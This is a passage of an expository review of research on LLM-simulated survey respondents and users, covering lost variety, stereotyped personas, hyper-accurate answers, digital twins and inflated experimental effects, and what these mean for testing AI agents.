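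### Why models lose variety

Part of the loss follows from predicting people on the basis of little information. Let Y be a person's answer and X the profile that the model receives. The variance of the answers splits into two parts,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The first part is the variation between the average answers of people with different profiles, and the second is the variation among people who share a profile. A model that gives each profile its average answer keeps the first part and loses the second. R is then the square root of the share of variance that the profile explains. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work in which persona variables explain less than 10% of the variance in human answers on many tasks, which would put R below √0.10, or 0.32. R would be 0.24, as in the Singapore study, if the 14 characteristics explained about 6% of the variance. The study doesn't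 report the true share, so this shows only that the explanation is plausible.

Conventional statistical models also compress the variety in human answers. In Taiwan, Ku and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard prediction program, on real answers from the same survey. Its R was 0.72, in the same range as the language models, while a simpler program that used only demographics had an R of 0.38. Powdthavee's two regressions also compressed the spread of life satisfaction. He told the language models to answer as the person "would most likely answer", which is a request for a prediction, so the wording may explain some of the compression he measured.

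But a simulated user is supposed to be one possible person, not a best guess about everyone who fits the description. A simulator that drew each answer at random from those of real people with the same profile would have an R of 1, however little the profile contained. Lack of information explains why a model can't tell which 50-year-old engineer tolerates benefits fraud, but not why none of its simulated engineers do, even when it answers 30 times for each.

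The remaining loss involves how models produce individual answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models describe a group's distribution of opinion better than they simulate it, as in the earlier example where a model described a 70–30 split and then gave the same answer 200 times. Özkan's results fit this. When he asked for the whole distribution at once, one of several methods for restoring variety, R rose from about 0.5 to between 1.26 and 1.37. That is too much spread, but the models could evidently produce more disagreement than their personas expressed.

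Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not help in Özkan's tests, where R stayed near 0.5 at every temperature from 0.3 to 1.3. This is unsurprising, because temperature T turns each probability p into a value proportional to p^(1/T). If a model puts 99% on one of two answers at a temperature of 1, it still puts about 97% on that answer at 1.3. The model also leans towards the same answer for nearly every persona, so the small amount of added randomness does not make personas differ systematically from one another.

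Why models lean so heavily towards one answer is less certain. The leading suspect is instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor (a base model) into an assistant that follows requests. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, assembled 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions on opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other matters, with participants from more than 130 countries. Models had to estimate how a population's answers would divide. The score is

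S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, equal split)),

where TVD is the total variation distance. A perfect estimate scores 100, and one no better than an equal split across the options scores 0. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, reached 40.8.

Thirteen of the base models could be compared directly with an instruction-tuned version. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (a correlation of −0.94), and on the most divided questions the tuned models did worse than the base models. On average, tuning still improved the simulation. Hu and colleagues estimate that it directly raises the score by 6.5 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and lowers it by 1.7 points by making their answers less varied.

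Their explanation is based on what each kind of training penalises. Suppose that people split 70–30 between two answers and a model puts everything on the first. The measure that underlies ordinary text prediction, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the real share and q the model's, becomes infinite because the model gives zero probability to an answer that some people choose. Tuning by reinforcement learning instead minimises a measure with the roles reversed, Σ q log(q/σ), where σ is a target that favours highly rated answers. If σ is also 70–30, the penalty for dropping the minority answer is only log(1/0.7), about 0.36. This small penalty allows collapse but does not require it, since a model that matched the target exactly would have no penalty. The argument therefore also depends on the target itself favouring typical answers, or on training never reaching the target.

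The *SimBench* evidence also has a weakness, because its base and tuned models differ in how they were tested as well as in their training. Hu and colleagues read the base models' estimates from the probabilities assigned to each option, but asked the tuned models to state percentages. They had checked that stating percentages suits tuned models better, so each type was tested at its best. A base model that can't predict how people answer, and so spreads its probability evenly, would also do well on questions where people's answers are evenly divided. Stated percentages also describe a population, and a model may lose more variety when it plays people one by one.

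A narrower version of the explanation is that safety training stops models from voicing unpleasant views. *SimBench* offers some support, since even the best models often did worse than a guess that divides answers equally among the options on questions about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies. The moral questions in Singapore that showed no spread in answers, such as those on bribery and terrorism, are also consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that most people condemn these things. Safety training can hardly explain why 96% of Özkan's personas agreed about food. Ku and colleagues tested the idea more directly by removing the internal feature that leads a model to refuse requests. R rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in one model, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 in another and from 0.67 to 0.45 in the third. These results are evidence against safety refusals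 as a general cause, but they provide little evidence about instruction tuning as a whole, because the procedure leaves most of it in place.

### From survey answers to an agent's results

Survey comparisons measure what personas answer, but an agent test depends on what they do. In a small attempt to connect the two, Özkan had GLM-5.2 book flights from Istanbul to Berlin as 60 of the Turkish personas. It chose the cheapest flight in 80% of the bookings. Income had some influence, with 32% of high-income personas paying for comfort, compared with 7% of middle-income ones. There were no human bookings for comparison, so it is unclear how much variety was missing, but one choice dominated much as it does in the surveys.

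Two invented examples show how lost variety could distort a test's result. In the first, impatience follows a normal curve, and an agent drives away every customer whose impatience is more than two standard deviations above average. That is 2.3% of customers, or 22,750 in a million. If simulated customers have the right average but half the spread, the same level of impatience is four standard deviations above average, and only 0.003% of them exceed it, about 32 in a million. A tester could run a million simulated conversations and conclude that the problem hardly exists. Even with the mildest compression that Powdthavee found, a 24% loss of spread, the count would be about 4,200.

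Reduced variety also makes common failures look rarer. If an agent fails everyone whose patience is more than one standard deviation below the real average, it succeeds with 84% of real customers. It succeeds with 98% of simulated customers if their patience varies half as much. Powdthavee's data contain a real example of a similar error. His models broadly recovered which income groups had the most people with very low life satisfaction, but often misjudged how many.

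The second example matters when simulated users can see what others do. In sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins a crowd once enough others have joined. Suppose 100 customers are deciding whether to complain publicly about an agent, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The customer with threshold 0 complains unprompted, which is enough for the customer with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have complained. If the thresholds are instead bunched near 50, the average customer is as willing to complain as before, but nobody complains because everyone is waiting for dozens of others. Halving the spread is enough to prevent any complaints, because the lowest threshold is then about 25.

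## Comparisons of free text: groups portrayed as outsiders see them

Surveys record which answer a simulated person picks, but a simulated user also has to write in its own words. Two simulated customers may want the same refund, yet one may keep mentioning that she is old or blind. There is no single correct message to compare hers with, so researchers detect caricature by comparing the model's text with other text.

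### How CoMPosT measures exaggeration

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) compares a model's text with other text from the same model. It sets two criteria for a caricature. *Individuation* means that a reader could tell the persona's text from an unspecified person's. *Exaggeration* means that the text expresses traits the model associates with the persona more than it responds to the topic. Individuation alone isn't a fault, because groups hold different opinions on some topics.

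For example, if the persona is a nonbinary person commenting on computers in an online forum, the method uses three sets of 100 comments: the target set, a topic-only set in which "a person" comments on computers, and a persona-only set in which a nonbinary person comments with no topic specified.

To measure individuation, a program turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A classifier is trained on 80% of the comments to separate target comments from topic-only ones. The score is its accuracy on the other 20%, where guessing would give 50%.

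To measure exaggeration, the program finds the words that are significantly more frequent in the persona-only set than in the topic-only set, and vice versa. It averages the embeddings of each group of words and subtracts the topic average from the persona average, which gives a direction pointing from topic to persona. Let c be the average cosine similarity between a set of comments and this direction. The score is then

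E = (c_target − c_topic) / (c_persona − c_topic).

When E is 0, the persona's comments are as focused on the topic as an unspecified person's. When E is 1, they lean towards the persona as much as comments written with no topic. If c were 0.1 for the topic-only set, 0.5 for the persona-only set and 0.4 for the target set, E would be 0.75.

Cheng and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4 with 15 personas, using forum topics and interviews based on contentious survey questions. Every persona passed the individuation test, with an accuracy above 95% in interviews, so the personas differed mainly in their exaggeration scores. In the forum, these were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. In interviews, an 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona among the five highest. Personas of men and women had the lowest scores.

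Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, relationships and finance produced the most exaggeration. When the team narrowed the topic of health in steps, the exaggeration score fell. A simulated customer returning a water bottle is therefore probably less likely to be a caricature than a simulated user having an open-ended conversation with a health coach.

The method uses no human text, so a high score could mean that the model exaggerates or that the group really does talk about its identity more. Stereotyped portrayals can also score low. GPT-4's "woman" did, although when no topic was specified, GPT-4 portrayed a woman delighted with her new vacuum cleaner.

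### Insiders, outsiders and the model

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, added a comparison with human participants. They recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 American identities defined by race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models answered in the same roles: Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The models were run in July and August 2023 and are now obsolete.

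One of the nine questions asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today. Two were about political issues, and three asked participants to judge whether messages were offensive or to rephrase text more positively. The other three, including one on chatbots in therapy, served only to compare ways of prompting the models.

Wang and colleagues removed words that named the identity, then found the insider's answer and the outsider's imitation closest to each model answer. They counted a model as misportraying the group if the imitations were significantly closer on average. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, for a total of 24 combinations of model and measure on the question about life in the group. The model's text was significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of the 24 for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a nonbinary person.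 On the political questions, it was significantly closer to the outsiders' in 32 of 48 combinations for a nonbinary person, but in only 15 of 48 for a White person. The tasks of judging and rephrasing text showed no such pattern.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Online text rarely states who wrote it, and when a phrase such as "a blind person" appears, the writer may well not be blind. White people seldom mention their own race, which could explain why they came out worst on the first question even though they are hardly marginalised. When asked to respond as a person with impaired vision to a question about immigration, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border.

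The direction of the problem is clearer than its size. For many identities, insiders and outsiders did not differ significantly in what they wrote, so a model's text can be closer to the outsiders' without being far from the insiders'. The 24 combinations also reuse the same human answers, so they are not independent tests.

The study also measured variety within each group in four ways: the share of words and word pairs that few other answers contained, the average distance between the answers' embeddings, the total variance of those embeddings, and how many points of a five-point scale the answers covered. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure for nearly every group. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five points. People rated their own answers on this scale while GPT-3.5 rated the models', which weakens that comparison,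 but the other three measures don't depend on a rater.

This is variance compression within a group. Model answers about nonbinary life, for example, kept returning to people ignoring one's pronouns, whereas one human participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 brought only the word measure up to the human level, and it did so by making the text incoherent.

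### Names and interviews instead of labels

If the problem comes from text *about* a group, a cue that usually appears with text *by* its members might work better. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This often moved the answers of Black personas closer to what Black participants wrote, except for Black men on Llama-2, but a gap remained. Names made less difference for White personas. A name also doesn't reveal impaired vision, so names are little use for personas with that trait.

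Lutz, Sen and colleagues tested the idea more systematically in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025). They combined three ways of conveying identity (a name, a plain label or a form-like entry such as "gender: female") with three ways of assigning the role. The prompt could tell the model "You are a Hispanic woman", ask it to think of a Hispanic woman, or present an interview in which the interviewee has already stated her race and gender. Five open models then wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 groups.

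Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas again had the most stereotyped and least varied text. The words that set groups apart included "resilience" for Black personas and "faith" for Middle Eastern ones. Some Hispanic personas switched from English to another language, although every prompt was in English. Names and interviews reduced the number of distinguishing words in all five models and nearly eliminated the language switching.

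Less stereotyped wording did not always mean more accurate opinions. Lutz and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 100 survey questions with those of real Americans, using a distance that is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.25 for random answers. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the distance was 0.14 with a direct prompt and a label, 0.12 with an interview and a label, and 0.14 with an interview and a name. Names can also mislead models. Given the name Mr. Jeanbaptiste, with a surname chosen to signal a Black American, one model described a history enthusiast from Paris. The larger Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than OLMo-2-7B on most measures.

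### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated either CoMPosT or the insider–outsider comparison on 2026 models. Wang and colleagues predicted that the faults would persist in models that learn mainly by predicting online text, but made no claim about models trained in other ways. Later work covers only parts of the question.

In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned answers to an American election survey into personas that read, shared and followed one another on a simulated social network. They used four models, including GPT-5.4-mini. With full personas, the network split almost completely by party. Removing the statements about party, past vote, and whom the persona loved or hated brought the share of cross-party ties close to that in real Twitter networks, even though the personas kept their ideology and main political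 concerns. Adding non-political interests did not have this effect.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience. Survey respondents give positions even on matters they rarely think about, and a persona turns each answer into a standing instruction. The Twitter data are only a rough benchmark because they come from legislators and politically active users, but the simulated networks changed greatly when the persona changed and the platform stayed the same. Similarly, a simulated customer might bring up the age or disability stated in its persona in conversations where a real customer would never mention it.

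Recent survey studies disagree on whether models exaggerate the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the simulated variation. A model could produce this increase, which can look like stereotyping, by reducing the variation within groups without moving the groups further apart. For example, if the real variance is 10, with 1 between political groups and 9 within them, politics explains 10%. If a model preserves the 1 but shrinks the 9 to 0.6, politics explains 1/1.6, or about 63%.

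Two other papers report contrary evidence. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity changed the model's answers by less than 2% of their error. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found that simulated groups were too similar to one another and too varied internally, which it calls "a hedge, not a caricature". It also warns that rare combinations, such as Black Republicans, can look especially hard to simulate simply because there are few real respondents to compare with.

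Labels may make personas in customer-service conversations write too much alike. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, had simulated users play eight customer types, including a "technophobe", with five agents. When the prompts described the types with adjectives and example phrases, the types barely differed on a measure of writing style. Specifying how often each type should hedge, ask questions or use polite phrases made them more distinct with most models. But the measure mainly captures spelling and word patterns, so it could miss a technophobe who says in every conversation that he is confused. Konnelly and colleagues also found that text could follow the specified style and still sound unnatural.

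### An older customer who is always confused

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) describes tests of financial and fashion websites in which one simulated user is "a retiree in their 70s" with "typical digital skills for your age", which the model has to infer. One purpose of the persona was to test whether the simulation captures the worse experience that older people typically have online, but a model that made every retiree helpless would also pass that test.

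*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what a model may fill in about an older person. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 wrote 594 short stories about everyday matters such as online banking. Younger characters helped the protagonist in about 55% of the stories about older adults, and some older protagonists were nervous of a touchscreen before anything had gone wrong. Older protagonists still solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories, compared with 57% for younger ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study has no human-written stories for comparison.

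To see how the caricature could affect a test, suppose that 30% of a bank's customers over 70 are easily confused by its agent. The agent succeeds with 50% of these customers and 90% of the others, or 78% overall. If every simulated customer over 70 is easily confused, the measured success rate is 50%. The developer then tries a version that explains every step slowly. It succeeds with 70% of the easily confused customers but only 80% of the others, some of whom lose patience and leave.

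| Customers over 70 | Original agent | Slower agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real (30% confused) | 78% | 77% |
| Simulated (all confused) | 50% | 70% |

The test shows a 20-point gain where real customers would see a one-point loss. Such an error can lead to a group getting worse service or fewer resources, which Luo, Arora and Guirado call allocative harm in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026). They distinguish it from representational harm, which comes from how the group is portrayed.

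Representational harm can occur even when the average is right. Suppose the simulated customers are all only mildly confused, and the original agent succeeds with 78% of them. The estimate now matches reality, but every transcript still shows a confused old person, although most of the bank's older customers are not confused. A designer who reads a hundred of these transcripts may add a prompt asking customers to fetch a younger relative, and overlook a competent customer whom the agent failed because it misread a pension document. Correcting the success rate against human results would not change the transcripts.

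Cheng and colleagues point out that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with, so asking readers whether a portrayal seems credible is a poor safeguard. Still, in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), human-written answers scored higher than model-written ones for every category of Bangladeshi persona, on a scale that included credibility and empathy.

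### Whether to simulate marginalised groups at all

Luo and colleagues argue that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. They are writing about public policy, but their reasoning also applies to agents that deliver public services. The records used to check a simulation may reflect discriminatory treatment, so a good match proves little. People who live in a community may recognise a false assumption that technical reviewers miss. Once a simulated result enters an official record, later decisions may treat it as established fact. Luo and colleagues therefore want communities to help choose the scenarios, outcomes and behavioural assumptions before anyone builds the model, rather than only comment afterwards, and to be able to contest the results.

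Wang and colleagues connect this to earlier disability research, in which sighted people in blindfolds stood in for blind participants but did not behave as blind people do. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) cites evidence that such exercises can lower people's opinion of disabled people's abilities. Its tool for interface designers represents patterns of use as editable rules and never produces text in the voice of a neurodivergent person.

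But a test that leaves a group out isn't neutral. When Sojib and colleagues asked language models for stories about "a person", the median protagonist was 30. Only 15 of 198 were 60 or older, and all of those came from Gemini. If simulated users follow the same default, a test with no older personas tests the agent on young adults, and an agent that times out before a slow typist has finished could pass. Luo and colleagues accept that simulations will have to omit some groups, and ask for these omissions to be prominently recorded. This warns people who rely on the results but doesn't protect the omitted groups from a faulty agent.

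Some tests could harm human participants, such as those that would have people at risk of suicide try an unproven chatbot. *VERA-MH* (2026) evaluates mental-health chatbots with 100 simulated personas, 90 of whom have some risk of suicide. Clinicians set the mix of risk levels and checked the finished personas. The procedure assigned age, gender and other traits at random to avoid tying high risk to one kind of person, though the paper warns that the model may still stereotype the personas. Wang and colleagues also consider simulation more defensible when it spares people distressing material or supplements a human study.

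Much of the dispute therefore depends on how a tester uses the result. To find faults, a tester can specify "types slowly" or "uses a screen reader" instead of "elderly" or "blind", which leaves the model less to invent. Wang and colleagues found that personas without sensitive demographic labels produced at least as wide a range of responses as those with them. A claim about how well an agent serves older people requires tests with older people, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) recruited real users by age, dialect and country for a test of this kind. The case is harder when a developer cannot afford to recruit anyone, because a strict participation rule would leave the group untested. A crude simulation that exposes a broken feature seems better for the group than no test, as long as nobody reports the simulated success rate as the group's own.

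## Repeated human experiments: answers too accurate and effects too large

Many human experiments measure how often people make a particular mistake, so they can show whether simulated people know too much. Most survey questions about attitudes can't show this because they have no correct answer. Experiments also measure how behaviour changes when conditions change, which is closer to what a developer wants to know when comparing two agents. Several teams have therefore rerun human experiments with language models as the participants.

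### Turing Experiments

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) calls such a rerun a *Turing Experiment*. The model has to reproduce the results of a whole sample of participants, rather than pass for one person as in Turing's original test.

The team gave each simulated participant little more than a name, combining "Mr." or "Ms." with one of 500 surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups. A program described the experiment up to the point where the named person responds, and the model supplied the response. The team adjusted the wording until the model nearly always gave a usable response, without looking at the experimental results, to avoid steering the model towards the human findings.

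The first three experiments used five GPT models that are now obsolete, and only the most capable, text-davinci-002, clearly reproduced all three human findings. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If they reject it, both get nothing. People often reject very unfair offers, although accepting would earn them more. Text-davinci-002 almost always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $1 or less, much as people do, while the other four models hardly responded to the size of the offer. Its answers also varied with the players' names, with simulated men accepting $2 from a woman about 60% of the time but simulated women accepting $2 from a man only about 20% of the time. Human studies have found gender differences too, though not consistently, so this gap could reflect a stereotype.

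The second experiment used garden-path sentences, which are grammatical but easy to misread, such as "While Anna dressed the baby cried". For all 24 sentences tested, simulated participants were more likely to call the sentence ungrammatical when it lacked a clarifying comma. The third was Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter orders participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks (the victim is an actor). In Milgram's study, 26 of 40 people continued to the highest voltage, and 75 of 100 simulated participants did the same. Most of the simulated participants who refused did so after the victim had stopped answering.

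Milgram's study was almost certainly in the models' training data, so Aher and colleagues wrote a new scenario in which simulated participants submerge a drowsy driver to wake him. Again, 75 of 100 obeyed to the end. They also wrote new garden-path sentences and got similar results. Memorization of the published studies is therefore unlikely to fully explain the results, though the new scenario closely resembles Milgram's.

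### A crowd that knows the melting point of aluminium

The fourth experiment concerned the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the median of many guesses is often closer to the truth than most individual guesses. Aher and colleagues took five general-knowledge questions from an earlier study with 52 participants and wrote five more. The prompt stated that the participant could not look anything up and should guess if unsure. The table shows the median answer to each of the five earlier questions, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in brackets.

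| Question | Correct answer | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) | 687 (0) |
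| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) | 340 (0) |

A range of 0 means that at least half of the simulated participants gave the same answer. With text-davinci-003 and the early ChatGPT model, that answer was exactly right for all ten questions. GPT-4 differed only in rounding the speeds of sound and light. Aher and colleagues named this the *hyper-accuracy distortion*. It already appeared on some questions in text-davinci-002, the model that best imitated people in the other experiments.

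They suspect the distortion comes from the training that makes models truthful and helpful. The davinci model, which lacked this training, gave widely scattered answers, and the distortion grew across its successors. But OpenAI had not published details of those models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of this training from the effects of other changes.

Hyper-accuracy also appeared when the character was too young to be that accurate. When asked for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how far away the moon is, GPT-4 had her divide 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and arrive at 166 days.

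### Digital twins

A name gives a model almost no information about how much a person knows. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether far more detail helps. They built each digital twin by giving GPT-4.1 one person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. These included 85 questions on cognitive abilities, so the model could see some of the mistakes the person had made. The team then invited the same people to take part in 19 new substudies and asked their twins the same questions. In total, 1,784 people took part, many of them more than once. The substudies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

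For each outcome, the team measured whether people who scored higher also had twins who scored higher. The correlation averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the model received only 14 demographic facts about each person. The team also measured accuracy, defined as 1 minus the average gap between person and twin as a share of the answer scale. It was 0.748 for the twins, 0.746 with demographics alone, 0.734 with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. An advertised accuracy of 75% can therefore be only slightly higher than the model achieves with no information about the person.

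Part of the problem is that people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction program on real answers to each question, and even with 650 people to learn from, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. Changing the language model didn't help much. The team tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

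Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. Two, *insufficient individuation* and *stereotyping*, also appear in surveys and free text. The twins' answers had too little spread on 154 of 164 outcomes. Detailed personal histories changed the model's answers surprisingly little. The twins' answers were on average 25% of the scale away from those of their human counterparts, but only 18% away from the model's answers with no persona and 13% away from its answers with demographics alone.

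*Representation bias* means that twins matched some people better than others. The better matches were people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. *Ideological bias* means that twins' opinions differed from people's in a consistent direction. For example, the twins trusted other people more, accepted hiring algorithms more readily and saw online targeting as less of an intrusion on privacy. This could matter for tests of AI agents, since a simulated applicant may accept an automated decision that a real one would contest.

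The fifth distortion, *hyper-rationality*, is like hyper-accuracy but covers judgment as well as knowledge. Twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers. They also showed neither the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, nor the compromise effect, in which people favour a middle option over extremes.

People tend to keep defaults, the options already selected for them. Twins showed no such effect in a newly designed experiment, but a strong one in a well-known published experiment. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the published result in training. If so, success on famous experiments overstates how well a model would predict people's behaviour in a new situation, such as a test of an unreleased agent.

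In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six other models on 16 experiments on biases in judgment, using data from the same panel of people. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced five of the 16 human results, four models reproduced six or seven, and even the best, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced only 11. Hyper-rationality therefore varies considerably among recent models.

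One experiment tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Participants estimated the number of African countries. The twins largely ignored the anchor, and with three of the models, at least 92% gave the correct number, 54. In another experiment, participants decided whether to accept a vaccine that carries some risk. About 45% of people typically refuse. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action. With the five models that have published rates, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused. A developer who tested a vaccination assistant on such users would see very little of the reluctance that the assistant would face from real people.

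### Telling the model to know less

A model can still answer far more accurately than people do when its persona says that the user is ignorant or makes mistakes. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested this on reading tests taken by Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The prompt asked the model to answer as a typical fifth-grader and added that the pupil "may not always answer correctly". The 1,198 real pupils answered 68.7% of questions correctly on average. Six models given the prompt answered between 95.6% and 98.5% correctly, and the newest, Gemini-3.7-Flash, had the highest score. Random guessing produced a distribution of scores closer to the pupils' than any of the models did.

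Balog and Bakken then asked two of the models to answer as a below-average pupil, and one largely failed to do so. They also changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average score matched that of real pupils, but the questions with wrong answers bore almost no relation to the ones real pupils found hard.

Restricting what the model could see worked better than telling it to be weak. The model read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and then answered from those notes without the text. The gap between simulated and real average scores fell from 28 percentage points to 4 for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 29 to 13 for GPT-5.4. Keeping facts at random worked about as well as keeping the most important ones, so most of the improvement came from the limit itself.

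The models' mistakes were still largely on different questions from the ones real pupils found hard. Question difficulty correlated at 0.90 between two groups of real pupils, but the correlation between real pupils and the memory-limited models was 0.30 for Llama and 0.22 for GPT-5.4. A tutoring agent tested on these simulated pupils would encounter about the right amount of misunderstanding, but would often have to explain things that children already understand.

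*StudentSim* (2026) calls the underlying difficulty a "competence paradox", in which a capable model asked to act as someone with partial knowledge falls back on its own reasoning and its habit of being helpful. It also cites teachers who found simulated pupils too attentive and their language too sophisticated. According to *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a valid simulation must explicitly specify what the learner knows and how teaching changes that knowledge.

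Simulated users of search engines have a similar problem, because people search differently when they already know the answer. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) had eight models write search queries for 100 short descriptions of why a person needs information. For the same descriptions, 263 people had already written queries. In one description, a friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for the symptoms in humans, but a model asked for guidance on "classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms that the friend would probably learn only from the results.

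The team flagged a term if it was missing from the description and from every human query, but prominent in documents that answer the question. With an ordinary prompt, 33.5% of the models' queries contained a flagged term. Telling the models to avoid unsupported terms, with an example, reduced this to 20.7%. Generating extra queries and discarding those with flagged terms removed 99% of the flagged terms, but that method needs human queries and relevant documents to identify what the user should not know.

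These rates are probably too high. Human annotators judged that only 45.5% of a sample of flagged terms required research, or 68.2% if they included terms a person might know from experience. Deleting the flagged terms worsened search results more than deleting other words did, so the extra knowledge had made the search engine look better on those queries. Across all queries, though, flagged terms explained less than 2% of the variation in scores, and other differences in vocabulary had more influence.

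Ma and colleagues also used language models as annotators. The models' judgments of what an ordinary searcher would know agreed closely with one another (0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but much less with people's judgments (0.21 to 0.37). So a developer who asks one model whether another model's simulated user knows too much may get a confident but wrong answer.

### Simulated effects that are too large

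Even if simulated people know too much, they might still react to a change as people do. Hullman and colleagues describe two large attempts to check this. Cui and colleagues (2025) reran 156 experiments from psychology and management, and Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had a model estimate the effects in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between simulated and human effects was roughly 0.85 in one project and 0.5 in the other, which is good evidence that models can often distinguish a strong treatment from a weak one. But in both projects the simulated effects were too large.

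Correlation does not detect such inflation. If every simulated effect were exactly twice the human one, the correlation would be 1, and a developer could correct the results by halving them. This correction works only if the inflation is uniform, and simulated effects that are absent in people suggest that it is not. Cui and colleagues reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the original main effects, but they also obtained significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

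A record of successful replications means little without the rate of false alarms. If a developer tested 100 changes that matter to people and 100 that don't, those two rates would produce a significant simulated effect for 81 of the changes that matter and 83 of those that don't, which would make a significant result almost worthless. This is too pessimistic as a general estimate, because both rates are maximums that depend on the model, and a human study can miss a small effect that really exists.

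Variance compression could produce some of the inflation. Researchers often express an effect as the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. In an invented example, a message raises support for a policy by 0.5 points among both real and simulated people. If the standard deviation is 2.5 among real people, the effect is 0.2. If simulated people have only 24% of that spread, as in the Singapore survey, their standard deviation is 0.6 and the effect is 0.83. The difference in points is right, but the simulated effect is about four times too large and would reach statistical significance with far fewer participants.

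The correlations in the replication projects are compatible with Li and Ji's conclusion, from their climate experiment, that realistic-looking answers are no evidence that simulated effects are right. A collection of unrelated experiments contains some treatments that obviously work and others that obviously don't, and a model can achieve a high correlation by telling these apart. Li and Ji compared eleven interventions with the same purpose, and the differences between such interventions are harder to predict. A comparison of two versions of an agent is usually more like their experiment than like the replication projects.

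Simulated effects can also be too small or absent. In Zhang and Ma's study, anchors barely moved the twins' estimates, and most of the models showed no sunk-cost effect in the human direction. Models may exaggerate a treatment's effect when the intended result is easy to guess, and underestimate it when the treatment works through ignorance or error. No study has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, a single correction factor could not fix the results.

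Expert intuition is little help in making the correction. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for both humans and twins. The 95% confidence interval of their predictions contained the human effect in all five experiments, but the twins' effect in only two.

### Users who are too hard to mislead

Hyper-accuracy is especially a problem when a test is meant to find out whether an agent misleads people. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes a false claim about a medicine's side effects, and that 60% of people but only 10% of simulated users fail to spot the error and are misled. If the developer then adds a link to the official leaflet, the share misled falls to 30% of people and 5% of simulated users.

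| Who talks to the agent | Misled without the link | Misled with the link | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Simulated users | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

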